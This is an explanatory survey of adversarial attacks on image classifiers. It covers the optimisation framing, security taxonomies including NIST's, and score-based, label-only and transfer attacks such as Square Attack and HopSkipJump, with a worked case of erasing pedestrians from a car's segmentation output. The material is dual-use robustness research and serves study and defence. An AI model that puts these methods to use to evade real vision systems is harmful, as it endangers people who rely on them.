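# Adversarial perturbations for vision systems: how attacks are classified and built from parts

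## What an adversarial attack on a vision model consists of

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, found by search, that causes a vision model to make a mistake. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds the change is called an attack. The change is often too small for a person to notice. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that a standard network labels correctly with 98% confidence. The same network mislabels the photograph after an attack changes each colour value by at most 4/255 of its range.

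Ordinary training gives no protection against adversarial attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a typical case, in which a network correctly labels 94.78% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, but 0% once an attack may change every colour value by up to 8/255. The second figure is the network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. In practice, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because nobody can try every permitted perturbation, and a stronger attack may succeed on images where a weaker one failed. A claim of robustness is therefore only as good as the attacks used to test it, which is the practical reason for studying the parts of an attack. The attacks discussed here happen at test time, after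 training, and do not include poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect in deep image classifiers. They searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image and network they tried. In one batch, unrelated photographs were all classified as "ostrich" after such changes. Random noise did far less damage. Handwritten digits were still classified correctly 51% of the time under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while perturbations found by search, about a sixteenth as large, reduced accuracy to zero. The perturbations also partly transferred to other networks. When somewhat enlarged, they fooled a network trained on a separate set of digits 43% of the time, compared with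 2.7% for noise of equal strength. Computer-security researchers were studying similar attacks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, used gradient descent to alter malicious PDF files so that detectors missed them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then proposed the explanation that much later work builds on or disputes, and introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs a single step.

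### Images, scores and gradients

To a program, an image is a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, commonly take in 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 on this scale is eight steps in the file's original values, or about 3% of the range. The list is a vector x, and a perturbation δ is a vector of the same length. The attacker adds δ to x to get the adversarial example, x + δ.

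A classifier F turns x into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by dividing exp(z) for each logit z by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A loss function gives a single number that is large when the model does badly. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss here is 0.41. If a perturbation then raises the second logit from 1 to 2.5, the label switches to the second class, the probability of the first drops to 0.36 and the loss rises to 1.02.

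Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attack uses the same machinery with the roles exchanged, so that the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g, has one entry for each colour value, and each entry measures how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, delivers this one too, at little cost. For a small enough perturbation,

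loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g · δ,

where g · δ means: multiply matching entries and add up the results.

Models for other tasks fit the same description with larger outputs. A semantic segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, produces a set of logits for each pixel, and its loss is the average of the per-pixel losses.

### One form for all attacks

Engineers at Volkswagen and the company neurocat proposed a general way to write attacks down. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, treat every attack as an optimisation problem together with a method that searches for a solution. The problem has the form

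minimise Obj(F, D)(δ) over δ, subject to δ ∈ A.

F is the model that the attack computes with, and D is the set of images it works on. The admissible set A contains all perturbations that the attacker can physically or technically apply. The objective Obj scores each candidate δ, with lower scores for those that better serve the attacker's aims. For a deep network, the search is rarely guaranteed to reach the true minimum, but this hardly matters because the attacker only needs a δ that works.

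A typical objective for N images x₁ to x_N is

(1/N) Σ loss(F(xᵢ + δ), tᵢ) + γ · size(δ),

where tᵢ is the wrong output that the attacker wants for image i. The first term falls as the model's outputs approach the wanted ones. The second penalises large changes, and γ sets the exchange rate between the two. The original search by Szegedy and colleagues has this shape with N = 1: they required x + δ to stay between 0 and 1 and tried different weightings in order to find the smallest δ that worked. An attack that seeks the smallest successful perturbation is a minimum-norm attack. Many attackers instead drop the penalty, impose a hard limit size(δ) ≤ ε, and look for the worst error inside it. That is a fixed-budget attack, and ε is the perturbation budget. An attacker who is content with any wrong label has no tᵢ, and maximises the loss on the correct label, which amounts to minimising its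 negative.

Each symbol stands for a decision the attack's designer has to make. The choice of F depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the victim model's internals and can compute gradients on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and may have to learn from the victim's outputs or compute on a surrogate model. The wanted outputs express the attack's specificity: any error, one fixed output, or an output that depends on the image. The function size(δ) is the imperceptibility measure, often an Lp norm, one of a family of formulas for the length of a vector. D reflects the attack's scope, which can range from a single photograph to nearly everything a camera records. The admissible set depends on whether the attacker can edit image files or can only put a sticker on a road sign.

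An attack also includes a search procedure, which may follow gradients or sample candidates at random. Researchers describe the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in a threat model. Each exchangeable part of an attack, such as the loss, the norm or the step rule, is a building block, and replacing one produces a different attack.

### A linear score with 3,072 weights

The smallest useful example needs no neural network. Take a model that computes a score s = w · x + b and outputs one class if s is positive and another if it is negative. Let x be a CIFAR-10 image, let each of the 3,072 weights be +0.01 or −0.01, and let the attacker move each colour value by up to 8/255, about 0.031. The gradient of s with respect to x is simply w, so the best way to lower the score is obvious: lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. Each move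 takes about 0.0003 off the score, and 3,072 of them take off 0.96. (Values already at 0 or 1 can move only one way; the sum ignores this.)

If the direction of each move is chosen at random instead, the moves are as large as before, but most of them cancel. A sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, here 55, so the score shifts by only about 0.017. This is why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, and why training on it gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random changes of +ε or −ε in every pixel, their one-step attack still fooled it 86.2% of the time.

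Whether 0.96 is enough depends on the image's score, s. If every value changes by the same size, the smallest change that brings the score to zero is |s| divided by 30.72, the sum of the absolute weights. An image with a score of 0.5 reaches the boundary at about 4/255, while one with a score of 3 does not reach it even at 8/255.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that high dimension makes models vulnerable. If weights keep their size as the number of inputs n increases, the aligned shift grows in proportion to n, while the largest change to any single value stays the same. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that networks normally start training with weights of typical size 1/√n, a convention that keeps signals stable from layer to layer. The aligned shift then grows more slowly, as √n,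 but the gap between it and the random shift still widens with image size. For a linear score with such weights and a budget of 8/255, the aligned shift is about 1.7 at 3,072 inputs and 12 at 150,528, while the random shift stays near 0.03.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raise a more serious objection. The score itself can grow with dimension just as the shift does, in which case higher dimension doesn't make the classifier easier to fool. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling it on 99% of the test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples at all. Every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other.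 The trained classifier spreads its weight evenly over the right half, so the label changes only when that half has turned grey. This takes a clearly visible change of 0.5 per pixel, about sixteen times 8/255.

Having so many dimensions does give an attacker many small contributions to add up, but it doesn't determine whether their sum outweighs the evidence for the correct class. That depends on the data and the trained weights.

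### How far this carries over to deep networks

A deep network alternates linear layers with nonlinear functions, so no single w describes it. Near a given image the input gradient takes the place of w, but this approximation may become inaccurate farther from the image. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested it on a trained ImageNet network by letting attacks change only a random subset of the colour values. If the approximation holds, changing a tenth of the values with ten times the budget should work about as well as changing all of them. The measured success rates followed this rule closely. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a nearly exact relation between the average size of a network's input gradients and its vulnerability. They used a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, well below the usual 8/255 (about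 3%), so their result is weaker evidence about attacks at the usual strength.

Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, apply the same small filters across the whole picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that they are fragile even before training, when their weights are random. A single gradient step of order ‖x‖/√d will very probably flip the output, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the input and d is its dimension. For an input with 3,072 dimensions, that is about 2% of the input's length, up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth nonlinear functions, which rules out the widely used ReLU. The result explains fragility at the start of training, but not why training fails to remove it.

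The linear example also leaves out curvature. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so many attacks take a series of small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. The example does not predict Tanay and Griffin's observation that perturbations against linear digit classifiers are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those against deep networks look like faint static.

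Other explanations start from what networks learn. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts then overlap, so changing one disturbs others. In synthetic settings, this alone was enough to create vulnerability. Salvatore and colleagues measured the region of image space that their non-robust CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to each class. The region's effective dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of the class, so almost any image lies close to the region of every wrong class. These explanations can all be partly true, and researchers have not settled how much each contributes.

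Adversarial training, the main defence, can be used without a settled explanation of why attacks work. As the network learns, the developer keeps computing new perturbations against it and trains it on the perturbed images with their correct labels, usually alongside clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to reduce a digit classifier's error under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

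## How existing taxonomies classify attacks

Researchers were already classifying attacks on learning systems when Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial perturbations in deep image classifiers. The earlier work dealt with spam filters and intrusion detectors, which monitor computer networks for break-ins. These systems only separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, and they face real attackers with something to gain. Image classifiers have many possible outputs, and in most experiments the attacker is hypothetical. Some of the older categories changed meaning when researchers applied them to images.

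### Categories from computer security

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks along three axes. The influence axis separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not affect training. The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, in which something harmful passes as harmless, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker accepts any error within a broad class. Adversarial perturbations are exploratory in this scheme because the attacker does not change the trained model.

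The axes were meant to help designers list the possible attacks before looking for defences. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) also uses them to define a game between attacker and defender. Influence determines the order of moves, and the other two axes determine which errors do the most harm. For example, if a spammer has one particular message to deliver, the harm to the defender comes from missing that message. If the spammer can use any of a thousand variants, the harm is spread over all of them.

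*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Barreno's axes fit within this description, with security violation and specificity under goal and influence under capability. Knowledge is divided into the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback from the system. Because the framework assumes a rational attacker, the three headings imply a best way of altering the data. An engineer can simulate that attack before the system goes into use, which a list of attack types doesn't explain how to do.

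The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability became the usual headings of a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends them even to researchers with no interest in security, arguing that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker has no limits, because such an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

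*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) classifies attacks on deep networks in a grid of four goals and five levels of capability. The goals are to lower the model's confidence, to cause any wrong label, to produce some input that receives a chosen label, and to make a given input receive a chosen label. At the highest level of capability, the attacker has the network and its training data; at the lowest, only a collection of inputs with the matching outputs. These capabilities are nearly all what Biggio classifies as knowledge. The grid has no axis for the size of the change, although the paper also introduces an attack that tries to keep the change small.

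### What the attacker may do to the input

By 2018, in the view of Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), work on defences had settled on an attacker with little connection to any real threat. They found the same rules, often unstated, in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an image drawn from the data and may add any perturbation up to a fixed size, usually in an Lp norm. Gilmer and colleagues asked what real attackers may do to an input, and distinguished five cases:

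- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker starts from a given image, and a person must not be able to tell the changed version from the original.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker starts from a given image and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television, because the viewers will put up with that.
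- **Non-suspicious input.** Anything goes if it looks real to a person. People on a building's banned list can wear any disguise that the guards don't notice.
- **Content-constrained input.** The input can take any form but must carry something, such as an advertisement in a spam email or working malicious code.
- **Unconstrained input.** A thief who holds a stolen phone up to a fake face has nobody to deceive except the phone.

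Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually make a visible one or start from a different image. The standard example in the literature was a stop sign with tiny alterations that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

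Some later evidence supports them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring. The sample is biased, however, because an attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong would not have been among the uncertain cases.

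This criticism applies to claims about security. Small perturbations can still be useful for testing how a model behaves, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons other than security to study them. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) similarly distinguishes between defining a hypothetical attacker in a threat model and establishing that such an attacker exists. A taxonomy can therefore include categories that no real attacker fits.

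Gilmer and colleagues also used the categories to identify flawed experiments. An attacker who knows a model's internals can do everything an attacker without that knowledge can. If a defence appears more robust against the better-informed attacker, the search probably missed adversarial inputs that exist, and the reported robustness is too high. They call this pattern hardness inversion. The same check applies to an attacker's goals, since causing any error cannot be harder than causing a particular one.

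### Surveys of attack methods

Survey authors instead wanted to organise a fast-growing collection of algorithms. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) classifies 18 papers by threat model, perturbation and benchmark. The perturbation category covers whether one perturbation serves a single image or a whole dataset, whether the attack minimises the change or only limits it, and how it measures the change. The benchmark category covers the images and victim models used in the experiments. It describes the test conditions more than the attack, but Yuan and colleagues included it because results on different datasets and models are hard to compare.

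Their table shows how narrow the early research was. Of the 18 papers, 15 include an attack that assumes full knowledge of the model, and only one includes a perturbation meant for a whole dataset. Only one covers images that are meaningless to people but that a network labels with high confidence.

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, criticised existing surveys as incomplete. They thought Akhtar and Mian's computer-vision survey covered real-life uses and theories of why adversarial examples exist well, but did not characterise the threats from a security standpoint. They also considered the emphasis on small perturbations a misconception. A fully automatic system cannot distinguish large perturbations from small ones, so both have the same consequences for its security. *SoK* (2024) argues that earlier systematisations fail to cover the attacker's information and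 capabilities properly, and extends them to include data, computing resources, and the code and settings used for training.

Assion and colleagues combined the security and survey traditions in one taxonomy tree. Its two main branches are the threat model, which describes the attacker, and the attack strategy, which describes the decisions the attacker makes to create a perturbation.

| Branch | Group | Dimension | Question |
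|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Goals | Specificity | Which output does the attacker want? |
| Threat model | Goals | Perturbation scope | On which images or in which conditions must one perturbation work? |
| Threat model | Goals | Perturbation imperceptibility | In what way must the perturbation go unnoticed? |
| Threat model | Knowledge | Model knowledge | What does the attacker know about the victim model? |
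| Threat model | Knowledge | Data knowledge | What does the attacker know about its training data? |
| Threat model | Capabilities | Input constraints | How can the attacker get the perturbation into the model's input? |
| Attack strategy | Attack input | Model basis | On which model does the attack compute? |
| Attack strategy | Attack input | Data basis | Which images does the attack use? |
| Attack strategy | Mathematical procedure | Optimisation method | How does the attack search for a perturbation? |

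The tree separates what an attacker knows from what the attack uses. An attacker with full knowledge of the victim model may still choose to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, and one who has the training data may use only a small part of it.

### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current taxonomy in March 2025, after an earlier draft titled *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the current version to supply a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides. It covers far more than perturbed images. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, the property the attacker wants to violate, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge.

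Attacks are classified first by the type of system they target. Predictive AI, such as an image classifier, outputs a label or a number, while generative AI produces new text, pictures or other content. Attacks on predictive systems can violate integrity, availability or privacy, as when an attacker extracts training data. The index lists supply-chain attacks under a separate heading. For generative systems there is also misuse, in which someone gets around the restrictions a developer has placed on a model.

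NIST calls attacks with adversarial examples evasion. It classifies them in the predictive half of its taxonomy, at the deployment stage, under integrity violations. The attacker needs control of the test data, meaning the inputs the finished model receives. The generative half has no entry called evasion. Its closest categories are direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. A perturbed picture shown to a chatbot therefore has no obvious place in the index.

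Vassilev and colleagues cite cases from ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. The evasion cases include a universal attack on the security company Cylance's malware detector and an attack on Proofpoint's email protection that used a substitute model. Researchers carried out both attacks as demonstrations.

### One attack in three schemes

Metzen and colleagues' attack on a car's segmentation network is a convenient test case. The network labels street scenes with classes such as road, building and pedestrian. The attacker computes a single perturbation that, when added to almost any scene, removes the pedestrians from the network's output and leaves the rest unchanged. The perturbation may change each colour value by at most ε. To find it, the attacker follows the gradients of the network itself and uses the network's training images.

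In the table below, "no category" means that a scheme has no dimension for the matter, even if the accompanying text discusses it.

| Fact about the attack | Barreno and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Assion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens after training | Exploratory | Deployment stage | Assumed for every attack |
| The network misses something dangerous | Integrity | Integrity, evasion | No category |
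| Pedestrians vanish and the rest stays | No category | No category | Specificity |
| One perturbation must work on most scenes | Indiscriminate, roughly | No category | Scope |
| No colour value changes by more than ε | No category | No category | Imperceptibility |
| The attacker knows the model's internals | No category | White-box | Model knowledge |
| The attacker can alter the camera's digital images | No category | Control of test data | Input constraints |
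| The search uses the victim's gradients and training images | No category | No category | Model basis, data basis, optimisation method |

Barreno's axes assume a system with two outputs, so applying them here requires treating the network as a pedestrian detector and each missing pedestrian as a false negative. The attack is then an exploratory, indiscriminate integrity attack, but the same description fits a spammer who disguises any of several messages to get past a filter. NIST's categories add what the attacker knows and controls, but they would be the same for an attack that made a network label one photograph of a robin as a frog.

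These two schemes describe a risk. People responsible for a car's security can use them to see when the attack happens, which property of the system it damages and what access it requires, and then, for example, protect the connection between camera and computer. The schemes don't contain enough detail to reproduce the attack, and they omit even the fact that the pixels change only slightly.

Assion and colleagues' taxonomy comes close to a set of building instructions. An engineer with all nine entries could write down the optimisation problem, but the finished program would also need a value for ε, the size and number of the search steps, and a rule for relabelling the pixels where the pedestrians were. Metzen and colleagues gave those pixels the nearest label that was not a pedestrian. Assion and colleagues' taxonomy has no entry for harm, so removing a pedestrian and removing a tree would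 have the same description apart from the name of the class.

Yuan's scheme lies in between. It has categories for the single perturbation, the limit on each colour value and the repeated steps. But the only target outputs it includes are a specific class and any wrong class, and neither describes an output that should stay correct everywhere except where there are pedestrians.

### Overlaps and dependencies

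In a strict classification, each attack falls into exactly one category on each dimension. The schemes don't meet this standard, and Assion and colleagues say that their options can overlap. For example, an attacker who sees only the final label and can submit only a few images fits two of their options for model knowledge. Gilmer's cases also overlap, since a change nobody can see preserves the content. In Papernot's grid, making the model assign a chosen label to a given input is a special case of producing any input that receives that label.

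The index in NIST's document by Vassilev and colleagues lists "Evasion" and "Black-box Evasion" side by side with separate identifiers, although every black-box evasion attack is an evasion attack. The body of the document makes black-box evasion a subsection of evasion, which makes more sense. Someone counting incidents by identifier could get different totals under the two arrangements. NIST's web page for the document has a June 2025 notice of an error on the page where the index begins, which a later revision may correct.

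Overlap between categories matters little if they serve as labels and an attack can have several. Dependence between dimensions matters more for anyone who wants to generate attacks by combining options. Barreno and colleagues say that their three axes are independent, which gives at least eight classes, and they supply an example for each. In finer schemes, the dimensions are no longer independent. In Assion's tree, model knowledge restricts the model basis, because an attacker who can neither inspect nor query the victim cannot compute a perturbation on it. Gilmer and colleagues connect knowledge with the order of play, since an attack that depends on a model's parameters has to come after the defender has built the model. Multiplying the numbers of options in all nine of Assion's dimensions would therefore count many attacks that nobody could carry out.

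Taxonomies also put the same feature of an attack in different categories. Assion and colleagues treat the requirement that a change be hard to see as a goal, Gilmer and colleagues treat it as a limit on the attacker's actions, and Yuan and colleagues include it under a separate heading for perturbations. Permission to query the model is a capability in NIST's taxonomy and a form of knowledge in Assion's. Yuan and colleagues include the number of times an attack updates the image in the threat model, though it fits more naturally with the search method because it is a property of the algorithm.

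The terms "specificity" and "targeted" cause the most confusion. Barreno and colleagues call an attack targeted if it is aimed at particular inputs, whereas Papernot, Yuan and most later authors call it targeted if it aims for a particular wrong output. The change makes sense because a spam filter has only one possible wrong answer for each message, while a classifier with a thousand classes has many for an attacker to choose from. A fugitive who wants a camera to identify him as anyone else is carrying out an attack that is targeted only in the older sense. A vandal who wants every road sign in a city to be read as "stop" is carrying out one that is targeted only in the newer sense.

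Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, noticed the clash and proposed two terms, "attack specificity" for the choice of inputs and "error specificity" for the choice of output. Assion and colleagues use "specificity" only for the output. Their "scope" describes whether a single perturbation has to work on many images, so it does not replace the older meaning of specificity, the choice of inputs. For example, an attacker may want the system to fail on every photograph in a collection and compute a new perturbation for each. Barreno and colleagues would call that attack indiscriminate, while in Assion's tree its scope is a single image.

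## What the attacker knows, and attacks without gradients

How an attacker can search for a perturbation depends largely on what they know about the victim model. The categories "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to describe this knowledge, because black-box attackers differ in how much of the model's output they can see.

### Levels of access

| Level | What the attacker sees | Search methods it permits |
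|---|---|---|
| White-box | The architecture and weights | Gradient search on the victim itself |
| Visible scores | A score for every class, for any image submitted | Gradient estimation, random search |
| Limited queries | Scores or labels, for a limited number of images | The same methods in thriftier forms, sometimes guided by a surrogate |
| Labels only | The winning class | Walks along the decision boundary, searches over directions |
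| No access to outputs | Nothing | Transfer from a surrogate |

Methods lower in the table also work for attackers higher up. A query limit can apply whether the attacker sees scores or only labels. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes limits on time from limits on money.

Some services show scores for only the k highest-scoring classes. Bhambri and colleagues describe how an attacker can still target a particular wrong label. The attacker starts from an image that belongs to the target class and moves it step by step towards the image under attack. Each step must keep the target class among the top k so that its score stays visible.

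Knowledge of data is a separate matter and affects transfer attacks most, because the surrogate has to learn the same task as the victim. An attacker who has the training data can train a surrogate on it. One who has only similar images can submit them to the victim and train on the labels it returns. An attacker with no images can generate synthetic ones and have the victim label those. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge noted in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that this last approach worked for handwritten digits but that nobody had shown it to work for varied photographs. An attacker can skip this training by downloading a public model that does a similar enough task. Attacks that query the victim directly, without a surrogate, need hardly any data, often just the image under attack.

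### Searching with scores

If the attacker can see scores, the most direct approach is to measure the gradient that backpropagation would have supplied. Let f be the loss computed from the scores, and let eᵢ be a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The slope of f along the i-th colour value is approximately

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

for a small step h. Each slope costs two queries, so an image with p colour values costs 2p. That is 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a typical ImageNet input, and it buys one gradient, which is good for one step.

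*ZOO* (2017) avoided the full cost by estimating the slope for randomly chosen colour values and updating them at once. It came close to a leading white-box attack in quality, though it needed more iterations. Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the colour values together. The attacker draws N vectors of random noise, ξ₁ to ξ_N, and computes

(1/(Nσ)) Σ f(x + σξₙ) · ξₙ,

where σ sets the size of the noise. For small σ, f(x + σξ) is about f(x) + σ(g · ξ), with g the true gradient. Noise vectors that point along g therefore get larger weights than those that point against it. Over many draws the f(x) part averages out and g remains. With N = 50 an estimate costs 50 queries whatever the size of the image, but it is rough, and the attacker needs many of them.

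*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026; first released in 2025) tested a method that maintains a group of candidate perturbations. Each round, it computes a weighted average of the candidates, with much more weight on those closest to success. Every candidate then moves towards this average and takes a random step, which is larger for candidates farther from the average. On CIFAR-10, where the attack had to produce a chosen wrong label and could change each colour value by at most 0.05, both this method and NES succeeded on every image. The consensus method took 494 queries on average and NES took 1,822.

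The consensus method lost its advantage on a harder task. Roith and colleagues required the attacks to produce a chosen wrong label on ImageNet and allowed 100,000 queries. Against the network Inception-v3, the consensus method failed on 3.5% of images, compared with 1.7% for NES, and used more queries on average. Results on two other networks were mixed. The researchers have no full explanation for the reversal.

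Random search doesn't estimate a gradient at all. The best-known example comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, and for a budget of ε per colour value it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by the full ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Inside it, reset the perturbation in each channel to +ε or −ε, again at random.
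3. Submit the result. Keep the square if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop when the label changes.

On a 224 × 224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide, and they shrink to 35 after ten rounds. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks apply small square filters, and a square patch covers more complete filter positions than any other shape of equal area. They tested this on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 0.05. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took an average of 401 queries. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced the average to 153, and giving each square a single sign per channel reduced it to 73, with no failures. On VGG-16, another network,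 the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone fooled it on at least half the images.

These counts are from 2019 but still compare well with later results. Roith and colleagues also used random squares in their consensus method, which averaged 96 queries on ResNet-50, more than the 73 reported for the original attack.

### Searching with labels alone

An attacker learns much less from a label than from a score. Most small changes to an image leave the label unchanged, so the attacker can't tell whether they helped. A small change affects the label only near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that the model already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original, and work back towards the original.

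Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced, does this by trial and error. It starts from random noise or, if the attacker wants a particular label, from an image of that class. Each round takes a random sidestep that keeps the distance to the original unchanged, then a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image; otherwise, it returns to the previous one. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of short sidesteps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them.

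On ResNet-50, the search found perturbations about as small as those from gradient-based attacks, but it took about 1.2 million queries per image. One of the white-box attacks in the comparison needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients. Finding an inconspicuous perturbation, rather than the smallest one, took far fewer queries.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) replaced the blind sidesteps with an estimate of the boundary's direction. From a point on the boundary, the attacker submits many slightly shifted copies and multiplies each shift by +1 if the copy's label is wrong or −1 if it is right. The average of these signed shifts points roughly straight into the misclassified region. The attacker takes a step in that direction, then uses binary search to find the boundary again on the line back to the original image. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), the step in round t equals the current distance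 to the original divided by √t, while the number of shifted copies grows with √t. *Back in Black* (2021) describes tests on defended digit classifiers in which HopSkipJump did better than Boundary Attack with the same number of queries.

A separate line of attacks considers only directions in which every colour value moves by the same amount, up or down, and looks for the one that reaches the boundary soonest. Measuring each distance exactly by binary search takes many queries. *ADBA* (2024) pointed out that directions can be compared without these measurements. If one direction fools the model at a given distance and another doesn't, two queries are enough to show that the first is better.

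*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the starting direction. The attack divides the image into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, as JPEG compression does. It measures how strongly each pattern varies from block to block, generates random noise with the same profile, and keeps only the sign of the noise at each colour value. None of this requires a query. On ResNet-50, the boundary lay at an average distance of 0.078 per colour value along such a direction, compared with 0.363 along ordinary random noise. The attack then improves the direction by flipping signs, treating neighbouring values with the same sign as one unit. This reduces about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units.

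The table gives success rates on ResNet-50, for 200 ImageNet images, a budget of 0.05 and any wrong label.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% |

The gain is largest when queries are scarce. It is much smaller against adversarially trained models. With 1,000 queries, the attack fooled one such ImageNet network on 48.5% of images, compared with 45.0% for ADBA. Liu and colleagues tested only attacks that accept any wrong label, and they expect that forcing a chosen label would be harder.

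They attribute the good start to networks being most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in natural images. The measurements only partly support this. On ResNet-50 the correlation was above 0.9 in both colour channels but 0.03 in brightness, the channel to which the networks react most. The correlation therefore doesn't explain why the starting pattern works on ResNet-50.

### Transfer from a surrogate

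An attacker who can't see any of the victim model's outputs has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose internals the attacker knows fully, and then give the perturbed image to the victim. The attack works only if changes that raise the surrogate's loss also raise the victim's, so the two models' gradients have to point in roughly similar directions.

Szegedy and colleagues had already found partial transfer between digit classifiers. How often attacks transfer depends heavily on the test. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that the usual budget of 16/255 is too large, because a change of that size can damage an image enough to cause errors in many models that share no particular weakness. They tested 500 images that every model under comparison had classified correctly, using one surrogate at a time and never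 querying the victim. With a standard ResNet-50 as surrogate, the best of seven attacks fooled three networks of other designs 71.9% of the time at 16/255, but only 14.3% at 4/255.

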